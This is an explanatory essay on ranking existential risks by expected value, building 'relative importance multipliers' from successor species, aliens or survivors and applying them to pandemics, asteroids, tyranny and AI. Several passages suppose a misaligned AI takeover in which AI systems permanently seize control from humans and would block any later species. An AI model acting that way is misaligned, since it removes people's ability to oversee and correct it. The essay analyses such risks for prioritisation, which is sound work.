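# Ranking existential risks by expected value: relative importance multipliers and how far the ranking depends on the numbers

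## Why the probability of a catastrophe does not settle how much it matters

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys all or most of the expected value of the long-term future, and an existential risk is the risk of such an event. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual candidates. Philosophers and forecasters try to rank these risks so that governments, donors and researchers know which to address first. The simplest method, ranking them by probability, is correct only if every catastrophe is equally bad.

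Two catastrophes can be equally likely but differ greatly in how much value is lost. For example, an engineered virus that kills every human but leaves other animals unharmed and a misaligned AI takeover might each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening this century. In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems with goals their developers did not intend permanently take control of the planet from humans. Humans lose their future in both cases. After the virus, though, apes and crows are still alive, and over millions of years the descendants of some such animal may build a civilisation. After the takeover, a later species probably never gets the chance to do so, and the value of the future depends on what the AI systems do with the planet. They might run factories that benefit nobody, or they might create minds whose lives go well.

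The expected value of an uncertain future is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so an even chance of a future worth 100 or one worth nothing has an expected value of 50. The baseline is the future to expect if the catastrophe does not happen, and its value is set at 1. It averages over futures that include human blunders and other disasters, so it is worth less than a utopia. The successor is whoever shapes the future after the catastrophe, which could be a later species, aliens, AI systems or a surviving human regime. A catastrophe's relative importance multiplier is the fraction of the baseline value it destroys. The more of that value a successor would supply, the smaller the multiplier.

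### Extinction and existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe can destroy most of the value of humanity's future without killing everyone, although many writers use the term to mean human extinction. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), describes two such cases. In one, the survivors of a nuclear war live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. In the other, a totalitarian regime uses new technology to control the whole world permanently, and most people live badly. A third case is extreme climate change, which could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer.

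Conversely, *Homo sapiens* could evolve so far that its descendants count as a different species. The human species would then be extinct, though nothing need have gone wrong. Humanity will also end eventually whatever anyone does, because the universe will run down. An ending as late as physics allows is not a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions, so the concern is premature extinction.

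*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to drastically and permanently reduce its potential. The definition therefore includes some catastrophes that leave survivors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described risks by their scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly) and probability, and reserved "existential" for those that are global in scope and terminal in intensity. A Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be horrible, but he classed it as endurable because humanity could recover.

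Nick Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four groups. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, humanity survives but never develops into a society of technologically enhanced beings. In a shriek, such a society arises but realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, it arises but gradually loses the things humans value.

The virus and the takeover both fit this wording awkwardly. A species that evolved after the virus would also be intelligent life that originated on Earth, and so, arguably, would the AI systems. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs. His example is a machine that turns the matter of the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, so he evidently did not think that machine would carry on the potential he had in mind. The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is not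 enough to determine which successors would carry it on.

Greaves argues that humans are special among the Earth's species because of their sentience, which gives them a high capacity for well-being, and their intelligence, which makes large populations, high living standards and space settlement possible. If other beings with both properties replaced humanity, the change need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, so a definition of existential catastrophe that refers only to the human species is too narrow. She adds that even AI systems without sentience could replace humanity without an existential catastrophe, provided they went on to create large numbers of other beings with high welfare.

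Defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" is not quite right either. If the Earth became uninhabitable while people flourished on other planets, the loss of the Earth's last inhabitants should not count as an existential catastrophe. But removing "on Earth" makes the definition too narrow, because the death of all life on Earth would then not count if an unrelated alien civilisation existed. Greaves ignores such aliens because the question is how much value an event removes, and their well-being is the same whether or not humanity survives. Aliens who would settle the space humanity left empty are different, because their gains would depend on humanity's absence.

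### Loss compared with what?

Greaves ends up defining existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value. A rival definition uses the loss of "potential", but she finds that this fails if potential means the best future still possible. Suppose a world dictatorship has a 1% chance of being overthrown and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The best future is still possible, so potential in that sense has hardly changed, but the expected value of the future has fallen sharply.

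A loss is a difference between two futures, so the definition needs a comparison. It also needs a zero point, because "a large fraction of the value" has no meaning until someone specifies what losing all of it would be. Greaves uses humanity's immediate and painless extinction. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where E(V) is the expected value of the future as things stand, X is that painless extinction, and α is a large fraction. She suggests 90% and regards 50% as reasonable too. She also requires the loss to be permanent.

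The "if" in the formula is causal. The right comparison is between what would follow from the event and what would have happened otherwise, leaving aside what the event merely reveals. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI technology has made impossible to remove, a fact known only to its inner circle. When everyone else finds out years later, an observer who simply updated on the news would sharply lower their estimate of the future's expected value. But the discovery did not cause that loss, because the takeover had already caused it years earlier.

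In her formula, E(V) includes the chance that the catastrophe will happen, whereas the baseline future assumes that it will not. This difference matters for ranking. The two values are almost the same for a risk of 1 in 100, but for a catastrophe with a 25% probability that would leave nothing of value, E(V) is only three quarters of the baseline.

Setting the zero point at extinction also obscures the value of any species that might succeed us. In an invented example, the baseline future is worth 100, the future after the virus is worth 20 because another species may evolve, and the future after the AI takeover is worth 5. If we treat the virus as equivalent to painless extinction, its loss on Greaves's scale is exactly 100% and the takeover's is 119% (95 divided by 80). If zero instead means a future without any value, the losses are 80% and 95%. The ratio between them is the same, so both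 scales give the same ranking. Mistakes arise when someone takes one figure from each scale, or assumes that extinction always destroys all value because Greaves's scale gives it a loss of 100% by definition.

### The probabilities that rankings start from

The best-known estimates are from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. They are his own judgements of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120, and he offered them as orders of magnitude. Aird (2020) put them in a public database with other people's estimates, including the median answers from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, where participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100.

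| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | 2008 conference: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 10% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 2% (single biggest) |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.05% (single biggest) |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 0.01% | – |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 0.0001% | – |
| All causes | about 17% | 19% |

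Ord's total also includes 2% for other human-made risks. His category includes premature extinction and much else, so one consistent person could not give extinction a higher probability than the whole category over the same period. Yet the conference's figure for nuclear war is ten times his. That gap reflects disagreement between people, and it is large enough to outweigh the effect of estimating two different outcomes.

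Newer numbers are scarce for causes other than AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reviews the literature cause by cause and relies mostly on figures from 2020 or earlier. One of them is an extinction risk from natural hazards of less than 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. He thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. He also uses "existential" and "extinction" interchangeably, so he wrongly presents Ord's 1 in 10 for AI as a likelihood of extinction. His asteroid figure, 1 in 120,000 for the coming century, is the chance that an object more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth, whereas Ord's 1 in a million is the chance that an impact ends or ruins humanity's future.

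Recent estimates of AI risk are plentiful and concern at least four different outcomes. The largest body of answers comes from a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in 2025. One question asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. The median was 5% for most wordings of the question and 10% for one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. He thinks their answers probably reflect published polls and the models' training, so they add little independent evidence.

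In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk answered a similar question with a deadline of 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median answer of 25% and a range of 5% to 95%. The sample leans high because people who work on these risks mostly already believe the danger is serious. In a comment, one respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. The question's wording is broad enough to include such outcomes, so the answers don't estimate the probability of extinction or, strictly, of existential catastrophe.

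Other figures do concern extinction alone. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives higher personal estimates from Geoffrey Irving, who put the chance at about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, another prominent researcher, spoke in the same week as Hubinger of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Some or all humans might survive such a loss of control.

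Forecasting panels often ask about deaths rather than existential catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gave a 10% chance of such an event from AI by 2100 and 15% from any cause. With slow progress, the figure for AI was 2%. These are not probabilities of extinction or existential catastrophe, because a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive, quite possibly with their long-term future intact.

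The institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants, asked about catastrophe and extinction separately, as the institute's economist Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Separate questions removed the ambiguity, but the estimates of domain experts and superforecasters (people with a proven forecasting record) still differed by roughly a factor of ten. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has since found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions with answers by mid-2025.

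Comparing probabilities of different outcomes can reverse a ranking even when the underlying estimates stay the same. In a comment on the February survey, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. Together, the two figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction. As an illustration, applying the same 25% to Ord's 10% estimate for AI gives 2.5%, just below his 3% for engineered pandemics. A table that used the extinction figure for AI and the existential catastrophe figure for pandemics would therefore rank pandemics above AI.

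Some published figures already combine probability with severity. In 2019 Christiano estimated that the risk of failing to align AI lowers the expected value of the future by about 10%, a number he said he had made up. David Denkenberger's 2018 model of nuclear war gives a loss of about 0.29% of humanity's far-future potential per year, calculated by multiplying the annual probability of a full-scale war by the damage it would do. Aird's database lists both figures alongside ordinary probabilities, but multiplying either figure by a separate measure of severity would count severity twice.

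## How a multiplier is built and used to rank risks

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes a prevailing approach that assigns roughly zero value to the future after either human extinction or misaligned AI takeover, which gives each a multiplier of about 1. The alternative is to estimate a separate multiplier for each catastrophe.

### From the baseline to the multiplier

Setting the baseline at 1 makes sense only if that future is good on balance, so someone who expects it to contain more suffering than happiness needs a different scale. The next step is to list the possible successors. After a pandemic that kills everyone, for example, both a later species and aliens might use the resources humanity left.

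Each successor then needs three estimates. The chance of a successor, r, is the probability that it arises and reaches a large future, given that the catastrophe has happened. A species that evolves intelligence but soon destroys itself therefore doesn't count. The duration share, d, is the time and resources the successor would have, as a fraction of those in the baseline future. The quality ratio, q, is the value it would create per unit of time and resources, again relative to the baseline. Their product is the replacement share, x, which is the part of the baseline value that the successor would supply. The multiplier, m, is the part that nobody supplies:

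x = r × d × q

m = 1 − x

score = probability of the catastrophe × m

Suppose a successor has a 60% chance of arising and reaching a large future, would have half the baseline's time and resources, and would create half as much value per unit of them. Then x = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 and m = 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. If the catastrophe has a 2% probability, its score is 0.02 × 0.85 = 0.017, so the risk lowers expected value by 1.7% of the baseline.

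Multiplying duration by quality follows from a common picture of the future. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots humanity's value at each moment as a curve over time and defines the value of the future as the area under it, which equals the curve's average height (quality) times its length (duration). MacAskill makes the same point in a comment on *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*. The duration share also has to include resources, because a civilisation that fills a galaxy can do more in a year than one that never leaves its planet.

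A future can have high quality and still lose almost all of the baseline's value because its duration share is small. In *Futures sustainability*, Tonn (2007) imagines a handful of humans living in relative bliss on an Earth rich in other species, after earlier generations have used up the concentrated energy needed to leave it. Their lives might be as good as any in the baseline future, so q could be 1 or more. But they are confined to Earth, and can live there only until the Sun makes it uninhabitable. If the baseline includes settling other star systems, then even though nobody has suffered a disaster, d is tiny and the multiplier is close to 1.

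The multiplier is 0 if successors would fully replace the lost value, and 1 if there is no successor or its future is worth nothing. It exceeds 1 if the successor would make the future worse than an empty one. It is negative if the successor would do better than humanity, in which case the catastrophe is an improvement. If r is low, the multiplier stays high under any reasonable assumption about the successor. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*, guesses that if humans went extinct, another species would have about a 10% chance of colonising space. If that species would do no better than humanity, x is at most 0.1 and m is at least 0.9.

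Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, use an earlier form of the formula, in which the expected value of human extinction equals p × the expected value of space colonisation by a non-human civilisation. The factor p is the probability of that colonisation. They allow a lower p if a late start means less space to settle, so p combines r with part of d.

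Their derivation also shows how q can be negative even if the successor has no malice. They expect a non-human civilisation to create a smaller total of the good and bad things humans care about, with a lower ratio of good to bad. Suppose the human future contains 30 units of value and 10 of disvalue, for a net of 20. A non-human civilisation that creates half as much in total, in a ratio of 1.5 to 1, produces 12 units of value and 8 of disvalue, for a net of 4, so q = 0.2. If the ratio is 0.6 to 1, it produces 7.5 units of value and 12.5 of disvalue, for a net of −5, so q = −0.25.

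Multiplying average figures for d and q can give the wrong answer if the two are related. Suppose a successor is certain to arise and is equally likely to come early, with d = 1 and q = 1, or late, with d = 0.2 and q = 0. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, and their product is 0.3. The true replacement share is 0.5, because the successor replaces everything half the time and nothing otherwise. The safe method is to calculate x for each case and then average the results.

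### Several successors and one set of resources

When more than one successor is possible, their contributions add up, but two civilisations can't both use the energy of the same star. Each successor should count only for the resources it would actually get, after allowing for the others:

x = s₁ × q₁ + s₂ × q₂ + …

Each s is the expected share of the baseline's time and resources that goes to one successor, and it replaces r × d. The shares can't add up to more than 1.

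The forum post *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* divides the problem similarly. Its first hypothesis is that space-faring civilisations will claim most of the resources whether or not humanity does. The second is that humanity would create about as much value per unit of resources as those other civilisations. If both are true, x is close to 1, and human extinction has a multiplier close to 0.

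The same post quotes a 2023 comment by MacAskill that shows why the chances of replacement should not simply be added. He thought one could reasonably hold that a technologically capable species has a 90% chance of evolving if humans die out, that aliens have a 90% chance of settling the solar systems humanity would have settled, and that the aliens' civilisations would be about as valuable as a human one. Adding the two chances gives a replacement share of 1.8 and a multiplier of −0.8, which would make extinction a large improvement. If the chances are independent, the probability that neither successor appears is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If we also ignore delays and treat all the civilisations as equally valuable, the replacement share is 0.99 and the multiplier is 0.01.

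When x is this close to 1, small errors have large effects. Lowering x from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles the multiplier and therefore the score, whereas lowering it from 0.11 to 0.10 raises the multiplier by about 1%.

A commenter in the thread *The x-risk model in particular seems to make bake-in quite conservative assumptions* also combined the two kinds of successor without double counting. The commenter put the chance that intelligent life does not re-evolve on Earth at 20%, then halved it to allow for aliens, leaving a 10% chance that no successor could use the resources. The multiplier m is 0.1 only if the successors would do as well as humans, and the commenter preferred human control to control by the next species. If both successors had a quality ratio of 0.5, x would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and m would be 0.55, more than five times as high.

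### Tonn's criterion

Bruce Tonn, a political scientist, had compared humanity with a possible later species in 2007, though he was asking whether human extinction might be good for life on Earth. His goal was for that life to settle a world outside the solar system before the dying Sun destroys it. He considered three probabilities:

- P₁, that humans avoid extinction and reach this goal
- P₂, that new intelligent life evolves if humans die out
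- P₃, that the new species then survives and reaches the goal, if it has enough time

Human extinction would be the better outcome only if P₂ × P₃ were greater than P₁, which Tonn thought very unlikely. If P₂ is lower than P₁, the product can't exceed P₁, because P₃ can't exceed 1. If P₂ is higher, the new species still has to be much more likely to succeed than humans are. Tonn saw no reason to expect that, because the new species could as easily do worse than humans as better. If P₁ and P₃ are equal, human survival is always the better outcome, because P₂ must be less than 1.

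Tonn's criterion gives a yes or no, but the same probabilities also yield a multiplier. If success is worth the same whoever achieves it, the baseline value is proportional to P₁ and the successor's contribution to P₂ × P₃. The replacement share is therefore

x = (P₂ × P₃) / P₁

and Tonn's condition for preferring extinction is x > 1, or a multiplier below 0. When P₁ and P₃ are equal, they cancel and x is simply P₂.

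The division by P₁ is easy to forget. Suppose humans have a 50% chance of success, new intelligent life has a 30% chance of evolving, and it too would have a 50% chance of success. A successor then has a 0.15 probability of arising and succeeding. Because the baseline future includes a 50% chance of failure, a successor that succeeds would have twice the baseline's expected resources. With r = 0.15, d = 2 and q = 1, x is 0.3 and the correct multiplier is 0.7. Omitting the division would give 0.85.

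### Harling's pathogen and asteroid

Robert Harling's *X-risks to all life v. to humans* (2020), an Effective Altruism Forum post inspired by a conversation with Toby Ord, compares existential risks by considering the possibility that another species could follow humans. Harling argues that people who study existential risk want to know how likely an event is to prevent a "grand future" of galactic expansion and vast welfare, but instead answer the easier question of how likely it is to prevent humans from having one.

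He therefore distinguished a human existential threat, which stops humanity from reaching such a future, from a total existential threat, which stops all life that originated on Earth from doing so. He added that even "total" might be the wrong word, since intelligent life could arise on other planets. An unaligned AI could endanger that life too, whereas climate change on Earth could not.

Harling's example compares two events in the coming century. In the first, somebody releases an engineered pathogen that infects only humans. In the second, an asteroid 15 kilometres wide hits the Earth, and no land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms survives. The pathogen leaves apes and other fairly intelligent animals unharmed, so he put the chance that intelligent life would not re-evolve at 70% after the pathogen and 95% after the asteroid. He offered these numbers only as illustrations.

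| | Pathogen | Asteroid | Pathogen ÷ asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability this century | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Chance that intelligent life does not re-evolve | 70% | 95% | 0.74 |
| Probability of losing the grand future | 0.7% | 0.0095% | 73.7 |

The gap falls from 100-fold to about 74-fold. Harling first published the asteroid's result as 0.095%, which made the gap look about sevenfold, but corrected it after a reader spotted the mistake.

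Another commenter objected that the example doesn't describe extinction. Both of Harling's events kill 99% of humans, which would leave about 78 million people, more than lived in the Roman Empire. The survivors would still know about crop rotation and have the stores of a modern civilisation, so they would probably rebuild. Harling agreed that 99% was too low. The calculation works only if both events leave no human survivors, or too few to recover.

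Harling also noted that a new species might suffer the same kinds of catastrophe as humans, and that it might take 1 million years to appear after the pathogen but 100 million after the asteroid. He didn't know how to include the delay in his calculation. In the multiplier, the danger of a second catastrophe lowers r and the delay lowers d.

He sketched a model that would handle both. It tracks how long life on Earth still needs to become safe from existential catastrophe, and how long the planet will remain habitable, which he put at 600 million years. The habitable time falls steadily, and a disaster either adds to the time life needs or ends the process. Life succeeds if it becomes safe before the planet becomes uninhabitable. In this model, human extinction and a lesser global disaster are both setbacks, though of vastly different lengths.

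Harling concluded that risks that threaten many species, such as nuclear war and climate change, deserve more weight relative to pandemics. So does AI, since an AI system that wiped out humans would probably also wipe out any equally intelligent species that evolved later. He took his probabilities from Ord's estimates, which he mistook for chances of extinction, as he conceded in the comments.

### Do the successor's values cancel out?

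A commenter pointed out that Harling seemed to assume a later species would do as much good with the future as humans would. Harling replied that nobody can tell whether the species that evolved after one catastrophe would have better values than the species that evolved after another. He argued that if each had a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, that 10% would apply to every catastrophe and so would not affect the comparison between them.

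The commenter's premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The commenter imagined one person who thinks a later species would do things 100% as valuable as humans would, and another who thinks they would be 10% as valuable. These two people would disagree about how much worse it is to destroy all future intelligent life than to destroy only humanity. Putting their figures into Harling's example, with d = 1, confirms this.

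If q = 1, the multipliers are

- pathogen: 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.70
- asteroid: 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.95

The scores are 1% × 0.70 = 0.7% and 0.01% × 0.95 = 0.0095%, and the ratio is 73.7, as before.

If q = 0.1, the multipliers are

- pathogen: 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97
- asteroid: 1 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.995

The scores are now 0.97% and 0.00995%, and the ratio is 97.5. The ratio returns to 100 if q = 0, because a successor with no value makes up for none of the lost value. It rises to 124 if q = −1, because the pathogen is more likely to leave behind a species that makes the future worse than an empty one.

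A common factor cancels from the ratio of two scores only if it multiplies the whole of each. The quality ratio generally doesn't cancel, because it multiplies only the replacement share, which the formula then subtracts from 1. It would cancel if the two catastrophes had the same r and d, but their multipliers would then be equal and therefore unnecessary.

In Harling's example, the pathogen ranks first whatever q is, because it is 100 times as likely as the asteroid. When the probabilities are close, the order can depend on q. If the probabilities were 1.2% for the pathogen and 1% for the asteroid, the asteroid would rank first with q = 1 (0.95% against 0.84%), and the pathogen would rank first with q = 0.1 (1.16% against 0.995%). Harling later accepted in the exchange that the effect on other species matters less if their descendants are unlikely to do anything valuable.

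### Adding duration and quality to the comparison

*Not all x-risk is the same*, a forum post by Nikola, includes the delay and the successor's values from the start. Nikola sorts catastrophes by whether they kill only humans, kill all life on Earth, or spread through the universe and make value impossible everywhere. The inputs are wild guesses. Nikola assumes that the universe stays usable for 100 billion years and that, if only humans die, another species takes over after half a billion years and creates 0.7 times as much value per year. That makes x = 0.995 × 0.7, or about 0.70, and m about 0.30. If all life on Earth dies, Nikola assumes that aliens arrive after 50 billion years and create 0.2 times as much value per year, so x = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and m = 0.90.

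Nikola gives the loss in the second case as 95% instead of 90%, apparently by mistake. Correcting this doesn't change the conclusion that the wider catastrophes are about three times as important as human-only extinction.

A single risk can also include different kinds of events, and its multiplier is then an average. Nikola considers someone who thinks half of all AI catastrophes would go beyond killing humans. If those catastrophes have a multiplier of 1 and the rest have 0.30, the average is 0.65, about twice the multiplier for a pandemic. Using a multiplier of 1 assumes that AI systems would create nothing of value after taking over, which means setting their q at 0.

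### Three invented risks

The next example compares three risks using invented numbers. A pandemic that kills everyone has a probability of 4%. A later species then has a 50% chance of reaching a large future, with 90% of the baseline's time and resources and 80% of its value per unit. A misaligned AI takeover has a probability of 3%. The AI systems are certain to get all the time and resources, but they create only 10% of the baseline value. A permanent tyranny that spreads into space has a probability of 2%. It also gets all the time and resources, but it creates half a unit of disvalue for each unit of value in the baseline future.

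| | Probability | r | d | q | x | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic extinction | 4% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.0256 |
| AI takeover | 3% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.0270 |
| Permanent tyranny | 2% | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 0.0300 |

The scores reverse the order by probability. The pandemic is twice as likely as the tyranny, but the tyranny's multiplier is 2.3 times as large, so the tyranny's score is 17% higher. If one risk is n times as likely as another, the less likely risk scores higher whenever its multiplier is more than n times as large.

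The tyranny has a multiplier above 1 because it prevents all of the baseline value, as an extinction with no successor would, and also adds suffering equal to half that amount. A successor that is certain to arise and have every resource therefore makes this catastrophe worse, whereas the same r and d would make the pandemic less bad.

Strictly, each risk has its own baseline, because a future without the pandemic still includes the chance of a takeover or a tyranny. Suppose that at most one of the three happens and that a future with none of them is worth 1. The future is then worth about 0.941 without the pandemic, 0.943 without the takeover and 0.946 without the tyranny. Using the same baseline for every loss removes these differences, which are too small to affect this ranking. The quality ratios matter much more. If the AI systems created a fifth of the baseline value instead of a tenth,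 the takeover's score would drop to 0.024 and it would rank last.

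## How long humanity's future, or a later species' future, would last

In the last invented example, the pandemic left a later species a 50% chance of reaching a large future, with 90% of the baseline's time and resources. Real estimates of these two inputs come from evolutionary biology and cosmology, and they vary enormously. The duration share also depends on how long humanity would have lasted, because it compares the successor's future with humanity's.

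### After a collapse, the likeliest successor is human

Most catastrophes that could destroy civilisation would leave some people alive. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about catastrophic risks, told Harling that a 99% death toll would leave about 78 million people. He thought humans could survive even Harling's asteroid. Crocodiles and the ancestors of humans survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and people today have food reserves and ways to produce food without sunlight.

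Shulman takes a similar view of nuclear war. In his 2020 *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, he agreed that a war fought with current arsenals is very unlikely to kill everyone directly. He was less confident about future wars, because arsenals could be far larger, warheads could be designed to spread more radiation, and the combatants might also release pandemic bioweapons and drone swarms that kill survivors in bunkers.

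Survivors of a civilisational collapse could probably rebuild quickly compared with the length of the long-term future. In 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021), Rodriguez, who has studied such collapses, guessed that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most. The survivors would know that agriculture and advanced technology are possible, and they would have artefacts to copy. Ord told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2021 that natural hazards have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity in any century, which is about 0.2% over 2,000 years. Humans were hunter-gatherers for most of the 2,000 centuries on which he based his estimate, so the estimate should roughly apply to survivors without modern technology.

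Recovery is still not certain. An essay from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, judges it significantly more likely than not, but notes that nobody understands what drives civilisational progress well enough to be sure. The forum post *Irrecoverable collapse* disputes the common assumption, which it traces to the philosopher Derek Parfit, that humanity would eventually recover if only 1% of people survived. *Population After a Catastrophe* raises the problem of falling birth rates, which today's world has centuries to solve before the population drops below a billion. A much smaller population would have less time and fewer people to work on it.

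Survivors might also stall partway through recovery. If earlier generations had burned the accessible fossil fuels and scattered the phosphorus and rare metals, a recovering civilisation could live with dangerous biotechnology for millennia before it had the resources to leave the planet. It might also recover with worse values. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a forum post by Vasco Grilo, argued that a war that wrecked the NATO countries would raise the chance of permanent totalitarianism, and that this matters far more than the small risk of direct extinction.

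The multiplier can include all of this if we treat the survivors as the successor. Suppose they have a 90% chance of recovering fully, lose almost no value to the delay, and create 90% as much value as the baseline. Then x = 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.81 and m = 0.19. A collapse with that multiplier would outrank an extinction with a multiplier of 1 if the collapse were more than about five times as likely.

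### The wait for another species

If nobody survives, r depends first on whether a species as capable as humans would evolve again. Grilo treats the wait as a random process with the same chance of success every year. If the average wait is τ years, the chance of success in any one year is about 1/τ, and the chance that no such species has evolved after T years is

e^(−T/τ)

where T is how long the Earth remains habitable.

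Grilo first set τ at 66 million years, the time since the dinosaurs' extinction. With a billion habitable years left, the chance of recovery was practically 100%. A reader objected that he had assumed a billion years without another large asteroid. Grilo then assumed that the next such threat and the next intelligent species were equally likely to come first, and doubled τ to 132 million years. The chance that no intelligent species returns rose to 0.05%.

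The doubling does not follow from his assumptions. If success is equally likely every year, an asteroid destroys no accumulated progress, so the average wait remains 66 million years. The wait gets longer only if evolution builds up to intelligence gradually and a disaster sets it back. For example, if evolution needed exactly 66 million undisturbed years and asteroids struck at random an average of once every 66 million years, the average wait would be about 113 million years. A τ of 132 million years is therefore plausible, even though the argument for it is faulty.

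The table gives the chance that no intelligent species returns for different values of τ and T. The two longest waits are illustrations.

| Average wait (τ) | T = 100 million years | T = 500 million years | T = 1,000 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million years | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 66 million years | 22% | 0.05% | 0.00003% |
| 132 million years | 47% | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 1 billion years | 90% | 61% | 37% |
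| 10 billion years | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Grilo's billion years may be too long. *A Reassessment Of The “hard-steps” Model For The Evolution Of Intelligent Life* (Cowing, 2025) reproduces an estimate that all life on Earth will end 1.0 ± 0.5 billion years from now. Large animals would probably die out well before the last microbes. A commenter on *Not all x-risk is the same* expects the brightening Sun to make the Earth significantly less habitable in about 500 million years, and doubts that this is long enough for a new intelligent species to evolve after a major extinction. One of Grilo's critics suggested 100 million to 500 million years, because the climate would change drastically long before the oceans evaporated. With τ at 132 million years, cutting T from a billion years to 500 million makes failure 44 times as likely.

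The first row of the table sets τ to 5.5 million years, roughly the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Grilo tried this value because Shulman pointed out that a disease that killed only humans would leave chimpanzees well placed to follow the same evolutionary course. With T at a billion years, the chance of failure is about 1 in 10⁷⁹.

Grilo did not believe this figure. He said the true chance of failure is higher because the model could be wrong, and that the wait might follow a different distribution. The wait would also be longer after a catastrophe that killed more of humans' evolutionary relatives, and a rogue AI would not let another species take control.

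A reader of his work on nuclear war gave an example of how such tiny probabilities can mislead. In 2007, a standard model put the risk of a mass default on mortgage-backed securities at about 1 in 10²⁰⁰, yet the defaults happened and caused a financial crisis. When a model gives a probability that small, nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

### Whether intelligence was a lucky accident

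All three of these short waits are estimated from the only known case of human-level intelligence evolving. This creates a selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to measure how long it took. Grilo acknowledged that his calculation ignored this effect.

Suppose asteroids strike a million Earth-like planets, each with 500 million habitable years left, and intelligence takes 100 billion years to evolve on average. About 5,000 of the planets would produce an intelligent species before becoming uninhabitable. Their arrivals would be spread evenly over the 500 million years, so about 13% of these species would have evolved within 66 million years of the impact. If the average wait were 66 million years, the figure would be 63%. Humanity's quick arrival after the dinosaurs is therefore about five times as likely with the short wait as with the long one. This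 is useful evidence for a short wait, but far from proof.

The physicist Brandon Carter applied similar reasoning to the whole history of life. Intelligence took a large part of the Earth's habitable lifetime to appear. Carter argued that it would ordinarily take longer than the host star lasts, and that the Earth was exceptionally lucky (Smithsonian Magazine, *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets*). In his model, life has to pass through several "hard steps", each very unlikely in the time available.

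The model can also be tested against the timing of the steps. If n hard steps must all happen within a habitable window of length W, the chance of finishing them by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. On planets where all the steps happen in time, the last one therefore happens, on average, W/(n + 1) before the window closes. If the Earth has been habitable for 4 billion years and has 1 billion left, a fifth of the window remains, which fits four hard steps. If only 500 million years are left, the best fit is eight.

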